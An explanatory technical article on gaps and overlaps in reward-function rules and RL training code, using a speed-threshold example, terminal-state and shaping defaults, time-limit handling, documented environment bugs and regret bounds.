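# Unspecified boundary cases in reward functions and learned control policies

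## What an unspecified boundary case is

An unspecified boundary case is an input for which a written set of rules contains no instruction, either because the input lies exactly where one rule ends and the next begins, or because several conditions meet in a combination that nobody listed. Such cases can occur wherever behaviour changes at a numerical limit, such as a speed above which a car should brake, an altitude below which a device switches on, or a pressure at which coolant starts to flow. Engineers who write requirements for aircraft and nuclear plants have studied them for decades under the name "incompleteness". They also occur in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. A person usually writes the rule that determines which outcomes earn a reward, and that rule can also omit cases.

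At each step, the learning program, or agent, receives an observation, such as the current speed and the distance to the car ahead, and returns an action, such as a throttle setting. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. It is often a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights. After each action, the reward function gives the agent a number, the reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the goal of training is to find a policy that maximizes the total reward over an episode. Most methods multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ is 0.99, so an agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps gets 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84. Control engineers call the agent a "controller"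 and the system under control a "plant".

### A reward with nothing at 30

Suppose a designer wants a simulated car to keep its speed under a limit and writes two rules:

- if the speed v is below 30, the reward is +1;
- if the speed v is above 30, the reward is −1.

In conversation this sounds finished. At v = 30, however, neither rule applies.

The hole is easier to see with the conditions written as sets. Let X be the set of all possible inputs, here every speed from 0 to the car's maximum. The condition under which a rule applies is its guard, and the two guards are

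G₁ = {v in X : v < 30} and G₂ = {v in X : v > 30}.

Coverage means that every possible input satisfies at least one guard, which here would require G₁ ∪ G₂ = X. Coverage fails because v = 30 satisfies neither guard. The gap is the set of possible inputs for which the specification contains no behaviour, here X \ (G₁ ∪ G₂) = {30}. Disjointness means that no input satisfies two guards that call for different behaviour. It holds here because G₁ ∩ G₂ is empty. The value 30 is the threshold, and the input v = 30 is a boundary case.

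The names coverage and disjointness come from *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996), a US Naval Research Laboratory paper on requirements written as tables. In one common type of table, each row stands for an operating mode, each column for a value of the output, and each cell holds a condition. Coverage means that, for any input, at least one condition in each row is true. Disjointness means that no two conditions in a row are ever true together. A table that has both properties and a row for every mode is a total function, which assigns exactly one output to every input. Without coverage it is only a partial function, and some inputs have no output.

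The gap depends on which inputs X contains. If the speedometer could return only odd numbers, the designer's two rules would cover every input. If the speedometer can fail, "no reading" is also a possible input, and the gap contains two inputs. In *Identify Inconsistent and Incomplete Formal Requirement Sets*, MathWorks, which makes the engineering software Simulink, suggests either writing a rule for the missing inputs or writing an assumption that excludes them. The assumption is riskier because the gap returns if an excluded input occurs.

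Some of these gaps come from ordinary English, because people use "below" and "above" as if they covered every value, though both words exclude the boundary itself. Even careful writers do this, as in the running example of Heitmeyer and colleagues, a reactor safety system with three modes for water pressure. In their description in words, the system enters the mode High when pressure rises "above" the constant Permit, but their formula has "at or above". Pressure in the example takes whole values from 0 to 2000. When it rises to exactly Permit, the system enters High according to the formula but stays in its old mode according to the description.

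### Points, regions and durations

The gap in the speed example is a single value with a strict inequality on either side. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, by Menghi, Balai and colleagues, uses a small table for a car's speed controller as an illustration, and the table has the same flaw. One requirement applies when the throttle value is greater than 0 and another when it is less than 0. When the throttle is exactly 0, only one other requirement could apply, and only if the previous speed was 160 km/h. At any other previous speed, the table has no requirement for zero throttle, even though it is an ordinary input.

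A gap can also be a whole region. Suppose the designer of the speed reward adds weather, so that the two original rules apply only on a dry road and a new rule gives +1 for speeds below 20 on a wet road. Each rule is sensible by itself, but none covers speeds of 20 or more on a wet road. Gaps like this arise because ten yes-or-no conditions, for example, have 1,024 combinations, and a person who writes rules by picturing typical situations will list only some of them.

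MathWorks' *Why You Should Collect Model Test Coverage Metrics* gives the example of a flight control computer that selects among airspeed signals from three sensors. The requirements didn't cover the case in which none of the three signals is valid. Tests based on those requirements left part of the design unexercised, and that part turned out to be logic that handled this case without a requirement to justify it. The fix was to add a requirement to hold the selected signal. Heitmeyer and colleagues describe a similar gap in the 1979 requirements document for the A-7 aircraft. Its weapons mode had no value when no weapon was allocated, and a later formal model added a mode "None".

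Rules about duration can also leave gaps. Menghi and colleagues give two rules based on how long the throttle has stayed above 3: one output if the duration exceeds 0.4 seconds, and another if it is shorter than 0.4 seconds. Neither rule covers a duration of exactly 0.4 seconds. In continuous time the gap would last only an instant, but a digital controller samples its inputs at fixed intervals. If it samples every 0.2 seconds, two intervals make exactly 0.4 seconds, so every run in which the throttle stays above 3 long enough spends a full sample in the gap. Rounding adds to the problem. The fixed-interval version of their rules rounds required durations up to a whole number of intervals, so "at least 0.3 seconds" means at least 0.4 seconds in practice.

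People most easily forget to specify what happens when no input arrives, because this does not look like an input. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, asks for a behaviour in every state for every possible input, and separately for a behaviour when nothing arrives for a given period. Her example is an altitude switch, which turns on a device when an aircraft descends through a threshold. The specification covers the threshold itself by dividing altitudes into "below" and "at or above". It also makes an altimeter reading obsolete after 2 seconds without a new message. Without that rule, the specification would not say what the switch should do if the altimeter stopped sending readings.

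Exact equality can occur often enough to matter because real readings and commands are seldom drawn from a continuous range, where any single value, such as 30, would have probability zero. Leveson's altimeter reports whole feet, and her specification treats every value above 2500 as 2500, so many different altitudes become the same number. Actuator commands can also collect at a single value. Many policies draw their actions from a bell curve that extends past the permitted range, and the software sets whatever falls outside to exactly the nearest limit. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), which trains a legged robot to skateboard, notes that the share outside is often not negligible. In a small calculation in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), that share was 18.8% for one way of fitting the curve and 3.3% for another. Some designs, including several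 in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026), use a smooth squashing function instead of clipping, so commands approach the limit but don't reach it unless the computer rounds them to it.

### Overlaps and wrong rules

Leveson sorts flawed requirements into missing, ambiguous and incorrect ones. A small change in the wording of the speed example can illustrate each type.

| Rules | Reward at v = 30 | Coverage | Disjointness |
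|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if v < 30; −1 if v > 30 | none | fails | holds |
| +1 if v ≤ 30; −1 if v ≥ 30 | both +1 and −1 | holds | fails |
| +1 if v < 300; −1 if v ≥ 300 (typing error) | +1 | holds | holds |
| +1 if v ≤ 30; −1 if v > 30 | +1 | holds | holds |

"At most 30" and "at least 30" overlap at 30, which is a contradiction only because the two rewards differ. Menghi and colleagues make the same point with two tables. One requires an output to equal both 1 and 2, which is impossible. The other requires it to equal 1 and to be at least 1, so an output of 1 satisfies both requirements. Their car table, which has no rule for zero throttle, also has a harmful overlap. When the previous speed is 160 and the throttle is positive, one requirement puts the new speed above 160 and another puts it below 160.

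Gaps and overlaps often occur together, and sometimes a single mistake causes both. Heitmeyer and colleagues show a faulty table row with the same condition in both columns, that the operator has overridden the safety system, when one column should have had its negation. As a result, both outputs apply if the condition is true and neither applies if it is false.

The typing error in the table is a different kind of defect. With 300 in place of 30, every speed has exactly one reward, so both properties hold and inspecting the guards alone would not reveal the error. The rule is wrong because it differs from what the designer wanted. At a gap, there is no rule to compare. Neither of the designer's two rules covers v = 30, so a test that compares the program with them will pass whether the program returns +1, −1 or 0 at that speed.

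### A partial specification and a total function

Written requirements can omit the case v = 30, but a reward function must assign it a value. In the standard definition, which *Reward Machines* (2020) also uses, a reward function is a map r : S × A × S → ℝ, with a real number for every combination of state, action and next state. The case v = 30 therefore needs a number before training, even though the designer's two sentences don't provide one. If nobody chose that number, it depends on how somebody happened to write the code. A default is the value or action that code or a network gives for a case the specification doesn't cover.

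Environment code often supplies a default reward without anyone noticing. The step function in *VisGym* (2026), a collection of test environments for agents that handle images and text, starts by setting the reward to zero and changes it only if the agent's action ends the episode. The zero is deliberate there, but if the two speed rules were written into a function with the same structure, it would return 0 at v = 30 with no sign that neither rule applied.

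Neural networks are total in an even stronger sense. A typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sums through fixed functions, and each of these operations has a result for any ordinary number. A trained policy therefore returns an action in the same format at 30, at 30.0001 and for combinations of inputs that never occurred in training. It also contains no written guards, so coverage and disjointness do not apply to its weights. Requirements engineers defined these two properties for rules that people write, and they apply directly to a hand-written reward function or to a specification of what a policy should do.

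An error message would be more useful, and some tools for hand-written control logic produce one. Simulink can execute a table of requirements, and a scenario that leaves an output without a value causes an error during simulation, according to MathWorks' *Analyze Requirements Table Blocks for Requirements Specification Problems*. An engineer who has no preference can enter a special "anyValue" output, which suppresses the error and records that the omission was intentional. The author of a reward function could similarly add a final branch that stops the program, but the definition of a reward function doesn't require one.

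A specification can state a default, and a case covered by that default is not a gap. In Heitmeyer and colleagues' event tables, a variable keeps its old value if no listed event occurs. This convention makes the table a total function, so even an unlisted event has a specified result. Under the same convention, the speed rules would give +1 to a car that has just sped up to 30 and −1 to one that has just slowed down to 30. Code that sets the reward to 0 before applying the rules would give both cars 0. Both programs follow the designer's sentences at every speed those sentences cover, but they give different rewards at 30.

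Leveson thinks absolute completeness is probably out of reach for most specifications and often not worth pursuing. She asks instead whether a specification is complete enough to distinguish wanted from unwanted implementations in the properties that designers and customers care about. By that standard, leaving out the reward at exactly 30 is a serious omission only if rewards of +1, −1 and 0 at that speed can lead to different driving. That depends largely on how much time the car can spend at exactly 30.

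## How reward code fills a missing case

A programmer can code the two speed rules, +1 below 30 and −1 above it, in several ways. The arrangement of the branches determines the reward a car gets at exactly 30.

### Four sources of a default

A common arrangement starts from a reward of zero, as VisGym's step function does:

```
reward = 0
if v < 30: reward = +1
elif v > 30: reward = -1
```

`elif` means "else if". At v = 30 both conditions are false and the reward stays 0, which programmers call falling through. Starting the reward at 0 is common because many rewards have several terms, and code that adds them one at a time needs an initial value.

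A shorter version has one condition and a final `else`:

```
if v < 30: reward = +1
else: reward = -1
```

A car at exactly 30 now gets −1. If the programmer tests the upper rule first, with −1 for v > 30 and +1 in the `else`, the same car gets +1. The `else` also covers cases that nobody considered. When the designer adds the wet-road rule, an `else` meant for fast driving on a dry road also gives −1 at 25 on a wet road, which may well be a sensible reward but is not one that anybody chose.

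The reward can also be left over from the previous step:

```
if v < 30: self.reward = +1
if v > 30: self.reward = -1
return self.reward
```

In Python, `self.reward` belongs to the simulated environment and keeps its value between steps, much like a variable in Heitmeyer and colleagues' event tables. Suppose one car sped up to 30, another slowed down to 30, and both have held that speed for fifty steps. They have the same state, action and next state but get different rewards. Training methods require the reward to be a function of those three things, and this code doesn't meet that requirement. If the reset at the start of an episode doesn't clear the variable, a reward can also carry over from the previous episode. A local variable would have been safer, because Python stops with an error when a function returns a variable that has no value yet.

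The fourth kind of default occurs when a sensor fails. Many programs mark a missing reading with NaN ("not a number"), a special floating-point value that also represents results such as infinity minus infinity. Any test of whether NaN is less than, greater than or equal to another value returns false.

```
v = NaN   # the speedometer has failed
if v <= 30: reward = +1
else: reward = -1
```

This code gives −1 for a missing reading. If the programmer rewrote it to give −1 for v > 30 and +1 in the `else`, every real speed, including 30, would get the same reward as before, but a missing reading would get +1. Testing every speed from 0 to the maximum would not reveal this difference.

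Branches can hide overlaps in the same way. If one rule covers "at most 30" and another covers "at least 30", both apply at exactly 30. An `if`/`elif` chain runs only the first branch whose condition holds, so the order of the branches determines which rule applies.

### Why zero is not neutral

The effect of a default reward of zero depends on how it compares with the other rewards the agent could get, because training compares policies by their total reward. This is true even though zero looks like the absence of a reward, which makes it a natural choice for a default.

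In a task that never ends, a designer can add a constant c to every reward without changing which policy is best. This raises every policy's discounted total by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), which is 200 if c is 2 and γ is 0.99. The designer of the speed rules could therefore have written +3 and +1, or −1 and −3, and meant the same thing. But the zero at the top of the code would stay the same, so it would be lower than both rewards in the first version and higher than both in the second.

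| Rules | v < 30 | v > 30 | Fall-through at v = 30 | Compared with the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | +1 | −1 | 0 | in between |
| 2 added | +3 | +1 | 0 | worse than both |
| 2 subtracted | −1 | −3 | 0 | better than both |

All-negative rewards are common in tasks where speed matters, because a penalty for every step encourages the agent to finish early. With the rules in the last row, a car that drove below the limit forever would collect −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, while a car that held exactly 30 would collect 0. The unspecified speed would therefore be the best one under these rules, but the worst under the rules in the middle row. The signs of the rewards alone determine whether that speed is favored or penalized, though training might not find such a narrow target.

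### The reward after an episode ends

The gap at 30 is narrow, but most episodic tasks have a much wider one, because designers seldom specify a reward for the time after the episode ends. The total stops at the last step, which is mathematically the same as sending the agent to an absorbing state, a state it can never leave and where every reward is zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that many algorithms implicitly assign this state zero reward.

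Suppose each step of driving gives a reward of −1, a crash ends the episode, and the designer has forgotten to add a penalty for crashing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a car that drives for 100 steps gets a total of −(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01 ≈ −63.4. A car that crashes on its first step gets only −1, so the best policy is to crash at once. If each step gave +1 instead, the totals would be +63.4 and +1, and the agent would gain by prolonging the episode, for example by circling near the destination without arriving. To make the ending neutral when the reward is −1, the designer would have to give −1 per step in the absorbing state too. Every total would then be −100, whenever the crash happened.

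Kostrikov and colleagues studied this bias in adversarial imitation learning, where nobody writes the reward by hand. Instead, a discriminator network learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output D lies between 0 and 1, and the agent gets more reward for actions that look like the expert's. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative. If the reward is zero after an episode ends, the positive formula favours long episodes and the negative one favours short episodes, whatever the expert did.

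Their worked example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A worse policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The expert never takes the step back, so a fully trained discriminator gives it a reward close to zero. With the positive formula, the step from 1 to 2 earns about 0.3 and the step to the goal about 0.477. At γ = 0.99 the totals are

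- expert: 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77
- detour: 0.3 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.3 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

The detour has a higher return than the expert's route because it collects the reward for the first step twice. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for that step were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal.

The reward's sign alone can teach an agent a good deal. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that returned 0.5 for every action, so each step earned the same positive reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations. With the same reward formula, the agent did not learn to imitate the expert on tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, even with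 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it didn't remove the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* remedies this by giving the absorbing state its own input and learning a reward for it. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks from the same demonstrations.

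The documentation of imitation, a software library for this kind of learning, is more cautious. Users must set a flag before training on episodes of varying length, because when an episode ends leaks information about the task. According to the documentation, the flag is acceptable if the ending is trivial and the task is hard, such as when a robot must solve a Rubik's cube without falling over, but users should disclose the leak prominently.

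### Shaping rewards at the last step

Many designers add extra rewards along the way to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. The standard safe method uses a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. A step from state s to state s′ earns the additional reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of n steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract the final potential. The starting potential is the same for every policy that starts in the same state, so only the final potential can change which policy is best, and only if it is nonzero.

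A potential left over when an episode ends can make crashing score higher than staying parked. Suppose the true reward for a 10-kilometre trip is +10 for arriving, −5 for crashing and 0 for staying parked, and let the potential Φ be the number of kilometres covered, with γ = 1. A car that crashes after 8 kilometres collects −5 + 8 = 3, while a parked car gets 0. If Φ is set to zero in every terminal state, the last step subtracts the 8 points and the crash is worth −5 again. A programmer who writes "Φ = kilometres covered" doesn't notice the missing case, because the formula also returns a number for a crashed car.

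A potential can come from a model instead of a formula. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision language model to guide the potential and keeps improving it throughout training. Despite these changes, the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same, provided that terminal states have a potential of zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a learned potential may not be zero in those states, so the programmer has to set it to zero explicitly.

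Some designers are reluctant to follow the rule because of its side effects. *Reward Machines* includes an example with γ = 0.9 in which an agent should fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. The potentials are negative, about −0.9 before the agent has the coffee and −1 after. Breaking a decoration ends the episode in a state with potential zero, so shaping gives the agent a reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for that step. Shaping adds the same total of 0.9 to every finished episode, so it gives no overall advantage to breaking a decoration, even though it rewards the step that does so.

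*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves terminal potentials non-zero. In a task with a reward only at the goal, setting them to zero gives the same total to every episode that misses the goal, however close the agent came. Leaving them non-zero may change the best policy, in exchange for faster learning. This is a deliberate and defensible choice, whereas nobody chose how to handle the missing case in the crashed car example.

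### Time limits that look like endings

Training software usually stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, such as 1,000, even if the task hasn't ended. If the code treats this stop as a real ending, it counts future reward as zero by default, although the task would have continued.

Many learning methods keep an estimate v̂(s) of the total reward to come from each state. After a step with reward r to a new state s′, they move the estimate for the old state towards a target. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the correct target for a task that has no natural time limit:

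- y = r if the task itself ended the episode;
- y = r + γv̂(s′) otherwise, including when time ran out.

Using the estimate v̂(s′) in the target is called bootstrapping. If a car drives steadily at 25 and gets +1 per step, its future is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the code counts the time limit as an ending, the target at the last step is 1. The car's speed is 25 in both cases, so the network gives both the same value, an average that is wrong for each.

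Some tasks do end at a fixed time, and for these Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input. Their simplest example has two states. The agent can stay in state A for no reward or jump to state B for +1, but each further step in B gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. Without the time as an input, the agent can't learn this, and its best policy is never to jump.

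The choice affects what simulated robots learn. On Hopper, an agent that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain some distance. An agent trained with bootstrapping at the time limit learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though its training episodes lasted only 200. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from bootstrapping, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily. It notes that researchers often overlook this detail or leave it undocumented.

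### Faults in real projects

The examples so far show what can go wrong in principle. *µPRL* (2025) provides some evidence of what developers run into. Its researchers collected 1,120 bug reports, fixes and related items from the code-sharing site GitHub and 1,667 posts from Stack Exchange question sites, 2,787 in all. They discarded false positives by hand and sorted the remaining faults into a taxonomy. These entries concern missing cases or endings:

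| Fault | Stack Exchange | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function not defined for the entire range of behaviour | 0 | 1 |
| Potential of the terminal step not fixed to zero | 0 | 2 |
| Flags for termination or timeout not set properly | 2 | 3 |
| Missing check for whether the episode has ended | 0 | 1 |

One example of an incompletely defined reward shows that the fault occurs, but not how often. The search favoured problems that somebody had noticed, such as GitHub issues labelled "bug", "defect" or "error". A reward that falls through to zero produces no error, and an agent that learns poorly because of it may look undertrained. The count also depends on judgement. Before discussion, agreement between labellers was 0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

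The second part of *µPRL* is a tool that plants faults in training programs to check whether tests detect them. Its three reward faults change the discount factor, make the reward sparser or change its scale. None of them removes a case, so tests could detect every reward fault the tool plants and still fail to detect a missing case.

Gymnasium, a collection of training environments, contained a clearer example in its simulated robots, which run in the physics simulator MuJoCo and have been used in hundreds of papers or more. In several of these environments, the agent gets a fixed bonus, `healthy_reward`, for each step on which the robot is "healthy", which roughly means that it hasn't fallen over. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, announced version 5 of the environments on 4 October 2024. According to the announcement, earlier versions had given the bonus on every step,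 even when the robot was unhealthy, and correcting this made learning faster.

According to Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the episode ends by default as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the undeserved bonus would cover only the final step. In that step the robot falls, yet it received the same bonus as for a good hop. Version 5 also corrected a penalty for contact forces that had always been 0. A penalty of 0 is a favourable default because hard contact then doesn't reduce the reward.

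The definition of "healthy" is also unclear at its boundaries. For the two-legged Walker2D robot, the torso's height must be between 0.8 and 2.0 and its angle between −1 and 1 radian. An older edition of the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page describes these ranges as closed intervals, so a height of exactly 0.8 is healthy. The newer development edition describes them as open intervals, so the same height is unhealthy and ends the episode. Both editions describe version 5 and give the same numbers. A simulated height will seldom be exactly 0.8, so the discrepancy probably has little effect on training, but someone rebuilding the environment from the documentation would have to guess whether to include the endpoints.

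The editions also differ on failed readings. In the older one, any value that isn't finite makes the robot unhealthy. The newer one omits this condition and tests only height and angle. A height of NaN still makes the robot unhealthy, since NaN doesn't lie inside any interval, but a robot with a joint velocity of NaN and normal height and angle would count as healthy.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

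Reward designers can also look for omissions before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight checks and apply them to 19 papers on training simulated or real cars by reinforcement learning. They examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly with help from their authors, and could calculate the totals they needed for nine.

| Check | Finding or example |
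|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | 13 of 19 papers reward a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre |
| Order of preference | 7 of 9 reward functions rank a drive that crashes halfway above a parked car |
| Risk tolerance | none of 9 requires safer driving than that of a drunk US driver aged 16–17 |
| Learnable loopholes | no blatant case; one car kept to the track centre when another line was faster |
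| Missing attributes | example: no term for passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | example: crash penalty and repair costs both count damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 papers leave out part of the problem specification |

The check for risk tolerance works by finding a break-even point. If G is the total reward of a drive, it solves

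G(parked) = p·G(arrival) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

for p, the share of successful trips at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. With the rewards from the 10-kilometre trip, 0 = 10p − 5(1 − p), so p = 1/3. A car that crashed on almost two trips out of three would still do better by driving. Knox and colleagues count each crash as half a trip, which makes this one collision every 10 kilometres. The most cautious published reward function would accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for the drunk teenager. Jaritz and colleagues' paper, one of the nine, used a racing game, where road-safety standards don't apply, but the others have no such excuse.

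Of the eight checks, the search for missing attributes comes closest to finding an omitted case. If the reward leaves out passenger comfort, harsh acceleration contributes zero, and the agent can use as much of it as helps with progress. The reward function still has a value for every drive, so this isn't strictly a gap. But the omission affects the total in the same way as a fall-through, and zero is again a favourable default for behaviour the designer would have penalized.

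To check for an incomplete description, Knox and colleagues look for the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step duration. Only one of the ten papers gave all four. If a paper omits the termination conditions, a reader can't tell whether a crash ends the episode, and so can't tell whether the implicit zero reward after the end favors or penalizes crashing.

Comparing preferences is the most adaptable of the checks, but it finds a missing case only if the designer chooses drives that expose it. Comparing a crash with a parked car would not reveal that a reward function has no case for a speed of exactly 30. To find that gap, the designer would have to suspect the threshold already and compare steady drives at 29, 30 and 31. Under either sensible reading of the speed rules, the drive at 30 gets the same total as one of its neighbours, while a fall-through gives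 it a total that matches neither.

### A branch that stops the program

The simplest protection against an unnoticed default is to write out every intended condition and let the final branch raise an error:

```
if v < 30: reward = +1
elif v > 30: reward = -1
else: raise ValueError("no reward defined for this speed")
```

The program now stops at v = 30, much as Simulink reports an error when an output has no value. It also stops if v is NaN, because both comparisons are then false. The line is equally useful when a language model writes the reward code, because all four kinds of default are valid code and a person may only skim it.

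To catch overlaps as well, the programmer can evaluate all the conditions separately and raise an error unless exactly one is true. This is stricter than necessary, because it also stops the program at overlaps where both rules give the same reward.

The extra comparison takes almost no computing time, but stopping on an error interrupts the run, which can be a serious problem if training has been going for days or if the agent is a physical robot in the middle of a movement. Ending only the current episode lets training continue, but it brings back the silent zero of the absorbing state. Recording the input and substituting a fixed reward also keeps the run going, and the record shows how often the substitute was needed. None of these measures detects an input that never occurs during training, so even after a run finishes without an error, the reward code can still lack a case for speeds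 the car never reached.

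## When a gap at a threshold changes what is learned

A missing reward at exactly 30 can affect a car's training only if the car sometimes drives at exactly that speed. When speed varies continuously, any single value has probability zero, so a gap at one value doesn't change the expected total reward. But the reward function itself can give the agent a reason to hold its speed at exactly 30.

### How much a gap can change the total

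Suppose two reward functions agree everywhere except on a set B of states, where they differ by at most d. In the speed example B = {30}. One version of the code gives 0 there and another gives +1, so d = 1. Now take a fixed policy π and let J(π) and J′(π) be its expected discounted totals under the two versions. At step t the rewards can differ only if the state sₜ is in B, so the expected difference at that step is at most d times the probability of being in B. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

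|J(π) − J′(π)| ≤ d · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ ∈ B).

Multiplying the sum by 1 − γ gives the occupancy of B, written μ(B), which is the discounted share of time the policy spends there. The bound is then d · μ(B)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a car that passes through 30 once, at step 10, can gain or lose at most 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 from the choice of default, while a car that holds 30 from the start can gain or lose up to 100.

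The argument works because the return is linear in occupancy. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the return as the inner product of occupancy and reward, which means multiplying each reward by the discounted time spent collecting it and adding up the results. A bound in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses only the largest difference between two reward functions. For one policy in one environment, it reduces to d/(1 − γ), as if the policy spent all its time in the gap, so the bound is the same for a change at one speed as for an equal change at every speed.

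The sum is zero exactly when the probability of being in B is zero at every step. This is the case if the starting speed has a smooth distribution and smoothly distributed gusts of wind disturb the speed at every step. Any finite default at 30, even a million, then leaves the policy's expected total unchanged.

The sum is positive if the car starts at 30, if a speed limiter holds it there, or if the reward code reads speed from a speedometer that rounds to whole numbers. It is also positive for most gaps that cover a region, such as the missing rule for fast driving on a wet road. The sum can be positive even when speed is continuous, because a precise controller without noise can hold exactly 30 for the whole drive.

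### When the best policy changes

So far the policy was fixed, but training chooses the policy, and with it the occupancy. Let π be the best policy under the first version of the reward and π′ the best under the second. Applying the bound once to each policy, and using the fact that π′ does at least as well as π under the second version, gives

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ d · (μ(B) + μ′(B))/(1 − γ),

where μ and μ′ are the occupancies of the two policies. The left side is the regret, the amount lost under the first reward by using the policy that is best under the second. If neither policy spends any time in the gap, the regret is zero and the default doesn't matter. It can matter if just one of them does.

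For example, suppose the car's speed takes only whole values up to 40, and the reward has an added bonus of 0.05 per unit of speed to encourage going fast. Suppose also that the car can reach any speed at once and hold it.

| Speed | Reward from the rules | Speed bonus | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | +1 | 1.45 | 2.45 |
| 30, default −1 | −1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 30, default 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
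| 30, default +1 | +1 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 40 | −1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The best speed is 29 if the default is 0 or −1, and 30 if it is +1. Changing only the default therefore takes the car from never driving at 30 to always driving at 30. If the designer wanted a default of 0 and got +1, the regret is 0.95 per step, or 95 over an endless drive at γ = 0.99, compared with an upper bound of 100.

Zero is an unfavourable default here. As in section 2, subtracting 2 from both rules would make it favourable, and the best speed would then be 30.

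Driving at 30 instead of 29 is a small change, but a gap that covers a range of speeds can move the optimum much further. On a wet road, the original rules give +1 below 20 and specify no reward for higher speeds. With the speed bonus and a default of 0, speed 19 earns 1.95 and speed 40 earns 2.00, so the best speed is the car's maximum. A default of −1 would reduce the reward at 40 to 1.00 and make 19 the best speed again.

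The change in behaviour can also be out of proportion to the change in reward. In the first example, speeds of 29 and 30 tie if the default is 0.95. Raising the default from 0.94 to 0.96 switches the best speed from 29 to 30 but raises the best total only from 245 to 246. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a paper about training language models, proves general versions of both facts. The value of acting optimally changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in reward, a limit of 2 in this example. But if two actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the best action from one to the other.

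To prove the second fact, Xu adds a small amount ε to the long-run value of one of the tied actions, then calculates which reward function would produce those values. That function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε and makes the chosen action the only best one. Where a single action is best for every nearby reward function, the best policy changes continuously, so most small errors in a default do not change it abruptly.

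Entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for randomness, removes the jump. In a single choice between speeds of 29 and 30, with the strength of the bonus set to 0.1, raising the default from 0.94 to 0.96 raises the probability of choosing 30 from 47.5% to 52.5%. However, the bonus also makes the agent choose the worse speed often.

Xu assumes a continuous reward function. Every function on a finite set of speeds is continuous, but when speed itself is continuous, the step at 30 violates the assumption. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) has a similar restriction. It defines a distance between reward functions and shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does. For continuous states, its proof needs a limit on how steeply the reward can change, and a jump at a threshold exceeds any such limit.

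### A best speed that doesn't exist

With continuous speed, the reward below the limit is 1 + 0.05v, which approaches 2.50 as v approaches 30. If the default at 30 is +1, the car can get 2.50 by driving at exactly 30. If the default is 0, it gets only 1.50 there, and no speed is best because below 30, a speed slightly closer to 30 always earns more. For example, 29.9 earns 2.495 and 29.99 earns 2.4995.

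Mathematicians usually exclude this situation by assuming upper semicontinuity, which means that the value at a point is never lower than the value that nearby points approach. *Compactly Restrictable Metric Policy Optimization Problems* (2022) relies on this property to prove that an optimal policy exists. A default of 0 at the threshold violates it, but so does a complete rule that gives −1 at 30 and above. The optimum is missing because the endpoint is penalized, whether the designer did this on purpose or by leaving a gap.

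*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) constructs a small example in which, as with the car, the agent does better as it approaches a point but worse at the point itself. The agent chooses among the actions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, plus their limit, 0. The expected payoffs of the nonzero actions get arbitrarily close to 2β, where β is the discount factor, but never reach it. The action 0 yields only β.

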